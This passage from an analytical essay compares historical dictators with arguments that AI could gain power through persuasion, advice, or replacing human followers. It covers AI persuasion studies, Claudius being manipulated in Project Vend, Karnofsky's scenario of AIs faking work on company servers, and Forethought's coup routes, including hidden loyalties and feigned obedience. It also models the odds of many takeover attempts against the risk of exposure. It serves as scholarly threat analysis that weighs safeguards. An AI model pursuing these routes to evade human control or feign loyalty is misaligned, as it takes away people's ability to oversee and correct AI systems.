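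The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 words almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached the debaters for eight hours with the system that had beaten them, and separately forced the AI to write short replies at a human pace. Under those conditions the two sides tied. Hitler made a few simple points to a packed hall, whereas the AI wins by giving one reader at a time more facts than a human opponent can type. It could talk to millions of readers at once, but each would have to keep reading.

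People can change their opinion without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did. In conversations of about seven minutes with 14,779 British adults, an AI either tried to persuade them to sign real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, or talked about something unrelated. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. In the second of two studies, persuasion raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

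The conversations that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and method, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight methods for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already supported it. Khomeini's declarations probably affected the marchers in much the same way.

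The result is mixed for the argument from dictators. Ord's word "convince" suggests that a ruler changes people's minds and they then act, but the April trial gives little support for that sequence. However, an AI might not need to change anyone's mind. It could look for people who already want something and get them to act at a useful moment, which is easier.

These actions required little of people, though. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that they paid people to take part, so the AI had a captive audience, and that the main obstacle outside an experiment may be getting people to start the conversation. In the first study, the AI persuaded people to give the petition's sponsor an average of eight pence more from a bonus. In a later trial with Save the Children, AI was more than three times as effective at raising real money as professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. But giving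 to a well-known charity is much less demanding than fighting for an unknown leader, or even keeping a secret for one.

People do make bigger decisions on a chatbot's advice when they have asked for it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice about their health, careers and relationships after twenty-minute conversations. They wanted help with a problem, so nobody had to order them to do anything. An AI with many such users could influence a great deal through advice, as long as each user still saw its suggestions as help.

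### A shopkeeper, a minister and an employer

Software already tells many people what to do at work, but they don't always comply. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes workers who get their stations or assignments from an AI system. One of them, at a multinational chain, said that someone from the company comes in to check whether the staff are following the system and nags them if they aren't. "Then we follow it for a while," the worker said, "but eventually, we just go back".

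Anthropic went further in the spring of 2025 with Project Vend, in which a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging service. It couldn't fill a fridge, so it asked workers from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, to do that for a fee. They did the work reliably because their employer had agreed to it in advance.

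The customers were a bigger problem because they talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. On 1 April it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it tried to alert the company's security team.

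By the end of the year, newer models had mostly stopped the losses in Anthropic's own shops. But Wall Street Journal reporters who tested a similar machine in their newsroom talked it into giving away nearly everything. They also forged board minutes that stripped the AI "chief executive" of its powers, and the system accepted them. Pretending to have authority therefore works on software too, and a system that runs an organisation through messages can lose control of it to anyone who writes a convincing one. Claudius never had any legal authority, since the money and premises belonged to companies whose staff could have ended the experiment at any time.

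On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI that had been a virtual assistant on the government's website, as a member of his new cabinet, responsible for public procurement. He said it would gradually take over decisions about government tenders and make them free of corruption. A week later it addressed parliament by video, appearing as a woman in traditional dress, while opposition members protested. They argued that the appointment was unconstitutional because a minister has to be an adult citizen.

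Diella had the title of minister but did not hold a separate office. The president's decree appointing the government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so any authority it used was his. Rama could withdraw the project, and the state's information technology agency, which had built Diella, could change it or switch it off. In December 2025 prosecutors put the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. If the suspicion is right, the people in charge of Diella were open to bribery, and a company that wanted a contract would not have needed to persuade the software.

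The best-documented case of an AI hiring people comes from a shop that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco in April 2026. The company gave an AI agent called Luna the shop, on a three-year lease, with a budget, a telephone and a payment card, and told it to make a profit. Luna found painters online and explained the job to them by telephone. It also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by telephone and chose two people for full-time jobs. The pay and the work were ordinary enough that people accepted without having to regard Luna as a great leader or even like it.

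Of all the deployments, this comes closest to what Ord meant by enticing people, and it took very little eloquence. It also depended on a company, Andon Labs, which was the employees' legal employer and guaranteed their wages, so they would still have had a claim to their pay if Luna had stopped working or fired them on a whim. Andon Labs had signed the lease and supplied the money, and it could overrule Luna or close the shop.

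## What the argument must assume

Like Luna, the historical leaders started with something besides words, though some had very little. The table describes each man near the start of his rise or, for Stauffenberg, just before his one attempt.

| | Hitler, 1919 | Stalin, 1922 | Temüjin, about 1180 | Stauffenberg, July 1944 | Khomeini, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of his body | Spoke in beer halls | Ran an office | Fought, married, shared danger | Carried the bomb | Preached and went to prison |
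| Known past | War veteran with no other career | Long-serving revolutionary | Chief's son with a khan among his ancestors | Colonel and staff officer | Senior cleric who had defied the Shah |
| Office | None | General Secretary | None | Fromm's chief of staff | Religious rank, no government post |
| Money | Army pay | Party funds | A sable coat | Army resources | Religious taxes |
| Armed followers | None | None of his own | None until Toghrul helped | Troops who would obey Fromm's name | None |
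| What words added | A small party's chairmanship, later some votes | Allies in the succession, later killing by order | Toghrul's help, then the trick that beat him | A few hours of obedience | Persistence and timing of the protests |
| Claim supported | Acquisition until 1921, exercise from 1933 | Exercise, and acquisition if committee work counts | Exercise, after 1206 | Exercise, above all on Hitler's side | Acquisition, at a distance |

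None of these cases supports the transfer claim, that software starting with no body, office or followers could gain power by using words. All five men had bodies, so comparing them can't show whether a body was necessary. Better evidence comes from Nakamoto's fortune and from experiments in which people followed a machine that researchers had put in charge.

People who cite dictators in an argument about AI may be drawing any of several conclusions. Some mean only that using power doesn't require a body. Others mean that words alone can win power from nothing, that an AI could act through someone in office, or that machines could replace a ruler's followers. Each conclusion needs its own assumptions, and dictators are much better evidence for some conclusions than for others.

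### Using power without a body

Von Wendt's example of the dictator, like Stalin's approvals by telegraph, shows that using power doesn't require a strong body. Applying the example to an AI requires assuming that people have given it a position of authority, or mistake it for someone who has one, and that they keep obeying it.

People noticed long before AI that rulers depend on others to carry out their orders. In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked why whole nations put up with a tyrant who is only one man. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, he argued that the tyrant is kept in power by "four or five who maintain the dictator", who have hundreds of people under them, and those people thousands more. He ruled out guards as the explanation because more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them. Two centuries later the Scottish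 philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed always have force on their side, so their rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". By opinion he meant the belief that obeying is good for them, or that the ruler has a right to it. Even a Roman emperor who treated his subjects like cattle had to keep his guards' support in this way.

Von Wendt uses dictators' dependence on other people to argue that a mind without a body could be dangerous, whereas La Boétie concludes from it that dictators are weak. In the introduction to his 1942 translation of La Boétie's essay, Harry Kurz says the essay assumes that people can free themselves from a despot by an act of will, without violence.

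This would not have been much use to Eduard Salyn, the NKVD chief who reportedly protested against Stalin's quotas and was under arrest within weeks. A person who refuses alone usually changes nothing except his own prospects. But refusal doesn't have to be common to be a serious problem for whoever gives the orders. Suppose that an order has to pass through *n* people, and that each of them carries it out with probability *p*, whatever the others do. It gets through with probability

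pⁿ

If an order depends on four people who each obey 90% of the time (all the numbers here are invented), it is carried out 66% of the time. If each obeys only half the time, that falls to 6%. A project that needs forty people at 90% each would succeed less than 2% of the time, which is one reason conspirators prefer small groups.

The formula underestimates the chance that a ruler in office will have his order carried out, because he can replace anyone who refuses. If each of the four officials who are 50% likely to obey has one possible replacement, who is also 50% likely to obey, that chance rises from 6% to 32%. Yezhov used this method on Salyn. Software that holds no office can also look for another helper, but it can't dismiss or arrest the one who refused, and he may tell the police.

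People also watch each other, so their decisions can be linked. If all four will obey or refuse together, depending on whether they believe Hitler is dead, then a 50% chance that each obeys is also a 50% chance that all four do. Singh explains coups in the same way, as contests over expectations. An AI that could shape what everyone believed would need less loyalty from each person than the simple formula suggests, as long as nobody it failed to convince could correct the others.

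The people nearest to a ruler do stop obeying fairly often. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* examines authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional process such as an election. Svolik could establish how 303 of them lost power. Regime insiders removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

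These figures are shares of the dictators who fell, so they don't measure how likely any one dictator was to fall. The line between insiders and the public is also blurry. Svolik's example of an uprising is the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had led Romania since 1965. In December 1989 his government called a rally in Bucharest, and the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, which didn't work, and then ordered the security forces to disperse the protesters. When the protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force. He was arrested within three days and executed after a summary military trial. The crowd started the uprising, but he could not survive it once the soldiers refused.

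The proportions may have changed since. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, find that coups have accounted for a smaller share of autocrats' exits since the Cold War, while popular protest has become more important. This may be partly because there are fewer military regimes. They made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and less than 10% when Kendall-Taylor and Frantz were writing.

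An AI that ruled through human officials would also be vulnerable to insiders. A bodyguard couldn't stab it, and it might be better than Ceaușescu at noticing trouble. But its officials could end its rule by agreeing to ignore its messages.

### Winning power from nothing

Ord, Russell and Alexander make a bolder claim, that words can bring someone to power. The table has no clear example of this in the literal sense, where someone starts from nothing and uses only words. Hitler in 1919 comes closest, but the army was paying him and supplying his audiences. Temüjin had only his family's connections for a while, but he then needed more than twenty years and a lot of fighting to gain power.

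Even a perfect example would prove only that such a rise is possible. To know how likely it is, we would have to count everyone who tried, including the failures that nobody cites. Hitler's party was one of many tiny nationalist groups in Munich, and hardly anyone remembers who led the rest. Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, got further than most. In March 1920 he declared himself chancellor in Berlin, backed by several thousand soldiers. Workers went on strike, many civil servants ignored his orders, and he gave up after about four days, even though he had a body, an armed brigade and possession of the capital.

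Leaving out the failures also makes talent look more decisive than it was. Biographers of a successful dictator search his early life for the gifts that explain his success. Hitler was a gifted speaker, but we don't know how many equally good speakers in the 1920s never drew large audiences. Nobody has compared whole careers the way Selb and Munzert compared counties.

None of this rescues a sceptic who says that such a rise could never happen. It also does less damage to an argument about AI than to one about a single ambitious man, because an AI might be able to try many times. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests backing several politicians at once and dropping those who stall. Suppose that an AI makes *N* attempts and that each succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success is

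1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, then 10,000 attempts give a 63% chance that at least one works. (These numbers are also invented, and nobody knows the real ones.) The AI would probably win even though nearly all the attempts would fail, as the historical record of would-be rulers suggests.

The argument must assume that a failed attempt does no harm to later ones, but one exposed attempt can do them enormous harm. When police find out that software has been secretly funding a candidate, they look at other candidates' money. The company that runs the software checks its other copies and may switch them all off. Politicians who had been listening to an anonymous adviser start asking who it is. The remaining attempts are then less likely to succeed, and some can't go ahead at all.

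To see how much this matters, let *r* be the probability that an attempt exposes the whole effort and ends it. If the AI makes its attempts one after another, up to a maximum of *N*, its chance of success becomes

q / (q + r) × [1 − (1 − q − r)ᴺ]

With *q* still at 1 in 10,000 and *N* at 10,000, the results look like this:

| Invented assumption about failure | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
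| No failed attempt affects the others | 63% |
| 1 attempt in 10,000 exposes everything | 43% |
| 1 attempt in 100 exposes everything | 1% |
| All the attempts succeed or fail together | 0.01% |

With a 1% risk of exposure per attempt, the AI can expect to get through only about a hundred attempts before somebody stops it. It could try to avoid this by making all its attempts at once, but a political career takes years, which leaves plenty of time for one of the attempts to go wrong.

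The last row covers a different problem. If the attempts all depend on the same trick, or on the same assumption about what people will do for software, then 10,000 of them amount to one attempt. That makes it less likely that any of them succeeds, whereas an order passing through several people is more likely to be carried out if they all react in the same way.

The size of *r* depends on how the world reacts to a failure, and people disagree about that. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes a future with scattered incidents of AI systems causing trouble, none of which leads the world to stop using AI. That seems plausible as long as AI earns its owners a lot of money and each incident looks like an isolated fault. It's less plausible if the incident is an attempt to take over a government. But people who catch an AI doing that might at first mistake it for a human fraudster with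 good software.

Timothy B. Lee, who thinks AI is very unlikely to manage without people within twenty years, makes the sceptical case in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He takes the prospect of superhuman AI seriously and agrees with them that the methods used to train AI can't guarantee that it will do what people want. But he thinks they are wrong to assume that superhuman intelligence would bring power over the physical world.

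Part of Lee's case concerns chess, which Yudkowsky and Soares often use as a comparison. Chess players start with equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. In the notation used for Hitler, both players have the same *p*, so only *s* matters. A rogue AI would instead begin with a "massive material disadvantage" against governments and large companies unwilling to give up their power. Chess players can also see the whole board, whereas Lee thinks elections and battles are too complicated for anyone, however clever, to reliably predict or control.

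He is right that intelligence doesn't cancel out a resource advantage. But Temüjin had a massive material disadvantage when he wore a wooden collar, and so did Hitler when he lived on army pay, so a disadvantage at the start isn't decisive. The unpredictability of politics would ruin an AI that relied on a single brilliant scheme, but it would do much less harm to one that made thousands of attempts that each took few resources, because that AI wouldn't need to know in advance which of them would work.

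Lee also has in mind an AI that starts outside every institution. But Luna had a budget on its first day because its owner wanted it to run a shop. If companies routinely give AI agents money and accounts, a rogue AI could start with whatever the company had given it, though that would still be far less than a government has.

Karnofsky imagines people on another planet who have only the internet to work with. They are a better analogy than a dictator because they start from much the same position as software. He also imagines a great many of them, so his argument doesn't depend on one extraordinary man being typical. He estimates that the first human-level AI systems could equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population in number. They can earn money through research or by trading on financial markets, so he doesn't have to claim that words alone would be enough.

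But people on another planet have their own land and power stations, whereas AI systems run on machines that humans own and can unplug. Karnofsky answers this separately. The AIs might find security holes in a company's servers and make it look as though they were working for the company while they worked for themselves. Meanwhile, they could get human allies to set up a headquarters elsewhere, and build up enough weapons and allies there that governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Until then, most of them would behave well, because they would see no point in a revolt that was bound to fail.

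He also asks the reader to assume that the AIs coordinate against humanity, and he postpones the question of why they would. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, because a few hundred million skilled workers would be a new great power if they shared a plan, but closer to a labour market if they worked for thousands of rival employers.

### Acting through someone in office

An AI that works through a president or a general can avoid most of these difficulties, as long as the official stays in office and keeps listening to the AI after he gets what he wants.

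Nobody in the table is in this position, but Franz von Papen was when he expected to control Hitler as vice-chancellor. His plan required Hitler to be chancellor, and once Hitler held that office he no longer needed Papen. Within about eighteen months, Hitler's men had shot two of Papen's closest associates, and Papen had left the government to become an envoy in Vienna.

Lee's gentler example is the scientists of the Second World War. Physicists such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped to build the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing helped to break German codes, but none of them ended the war with much political power. Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman stayed in charge. Lee argues that this was because a clever idea was useless until a government had enriched the uranium or intercepted the messages, and only the leaders could order that.

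Most of these scientists weren't trying to gain power, so they are a weak test of what a clever adviser who wanted it could do. Szilard is a better test. In July 1945 he circulated a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly announced terms of surrender. Some seventy scientists signed it, but Truman probably never saw it. Although Szilard had helped start the project, other people decided what reached the president.

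An AI adviser might do better than Szilard because officials could already be using it. Thousands of them could consult the same system every day, including those who decide what the president reads. It would remember every conversation and would never be absent through illness, as Trotsky was while somebody else ran the office. An official who had used it for years might also lose the ability to tell when its advice was bad.

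Lee answers that an official can ask another AI. He doubts that the best system will be far ahead of its rivals for long, so the important comparison is between the best AI and humans advised by the second best. Karnofsky thinks this kind of balance won't help if the AIs share goals and are willing to cooperate against people. Whether they would is probably the most important disagreement about this version. Asking a second adviser that isn't independent only makes the official more confident, but an independent one can warn him about the first, much as Fromm's telephone call to Keitel gave Fromm a source the conspirators didn't control.

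An adviser could also gain power gradually, as Svolik thinks a few dictators do. In his theory, a dictator usually starts out sharing power with allies, and only their threat to overthrow him stops him from taking more. Rebellion is dangerous and might fail, so they may let a small grab for power pass. After several such grabs he can be too strong for them to threaten, which is roughly how Stalin went from first among equals to a ruler who could have any of his colleagues shot. Svolik expects this outcome to be rare but to recur in every kind of dictatorship.

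A ministry might follow a similar path if it let software draft its letters, then choose its staff, and then set its budget. At first, cancelling the software contract would only be inconvenient, whereas Stalin's colleagues risked their lives if they moved against him. Cancelling would become dangerous once the staff no longer knew how to work without the software, or once the minister owed his position to it.

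Officials also lose power, often because of the people around them. This would hurt an AI that had allied itself with one official, though less than it hurt Papen or Yezhov, because a new minister who dismisses all his predecessor's advisers may well keep the software.

### Replacing the followers

Everyone in the table who gained or used power depended on other people to carry out his orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Forethought's report on how a small group might use AI to seize a state, also notes that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power". They need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy going. Forethought is concerned that AI could do all of these jobs, so that a ruler would no longer need to persuade, pay or frighten anybody into doing them.

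This may well be the most serious of the four versions, but it no longer relies on the example of dictators. Stalin always had followers, so he is evidence of how much a ruler needs them, not that a ruler could do without them. The disembodiment objection is also partly right about this version, because someone or something, in this case a robot, still has to carry the rifle.

Replacing officials with machines can make an order much more likely to get through. With the four officials who each obey half the time, an order gets through only 6% of the time. Replacing three of them with machines that work 99% of the time raises this to 49%, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the last human. Replacing him too raises it to 96%, and the dictator would then no longer need even the four or five supporters La Boétie thought he relied on.

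Forethought describes several ways machines might come to obey the wrong person. A head of state could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, with nothing settled about what they should do if an order is illegal. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden loyalty to him into their successors, including those that later run weapons. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else could take over robots an army had already deployed, or a group could secretly build its own. A plotter wouldn't have to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the others from intervening.

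The argument assumes machines that can do the work of soldiers and, in the long run, of most other people. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, though robots that matched people at every task would require much more progress. Unless the machines are built up in secret, the argument also assumes that armies will have deployed them before the coup. Forethought expects competition between countries to push armies to do this, especially in a crisis.

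Most of the plotters in the report are humans who already have authority, such as presidents, generals and company executives. That makes the story easier to believe, since they don't need to explain to anyone who they are. An AI with aims of its own appears only indirectly, when someone stages a coup with systems that only pretend to be loyal. Forethought thinks such a coup could well succeed until the systems took power from its leader. The AI would begin with borrowed authority, as Stauffenberg did when he used Fromm's name, but it would need people to believe in that authority only until the machines were in place.

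Forethought's remedies would restore some of the lost chances to refuse orders. Armies could buy systems from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems would not be enough for a coup. Junior officers could each control a small group of robots, so that a general would have to go through officers who could say no. The robots could also refuse illegal orders. An off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement would let people stop the robots if the other safeguards failed.

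Teaching robots to refuse orders is the most awkward of these proposals. Forethought recognises that people may not trust a machine to decide what is legal, particularly in a constitutional crisis when the courts and the president disagree. Refusal is a sensible protection against a president who wants to be a dictator, but for anyone who worries mainly about the AI, a robot army that can overrule its human commanders is part of the danger. The two fears therefore require different machines. Keeping junior officers in charge of small groups of robots helps with both, but the army would be slower and would still have to employ people.

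Replacement also can't happen all at once. Somebody has to design the robots, pay for them, build the factories and agree to hand over the weapons, and until that work is finished the would-be ruler needs human cooperation as much as Stalin did. Unlike the officials who received order 00447, the people who do this work may not know what they are helping to bring about. An engineer who improves a robot's grip, or an official who approves its purchase, sees an ordinary product with a good business case, and so lacks the reason to refuse that a soldier has when he sees the crowd he is ordered to fire on.
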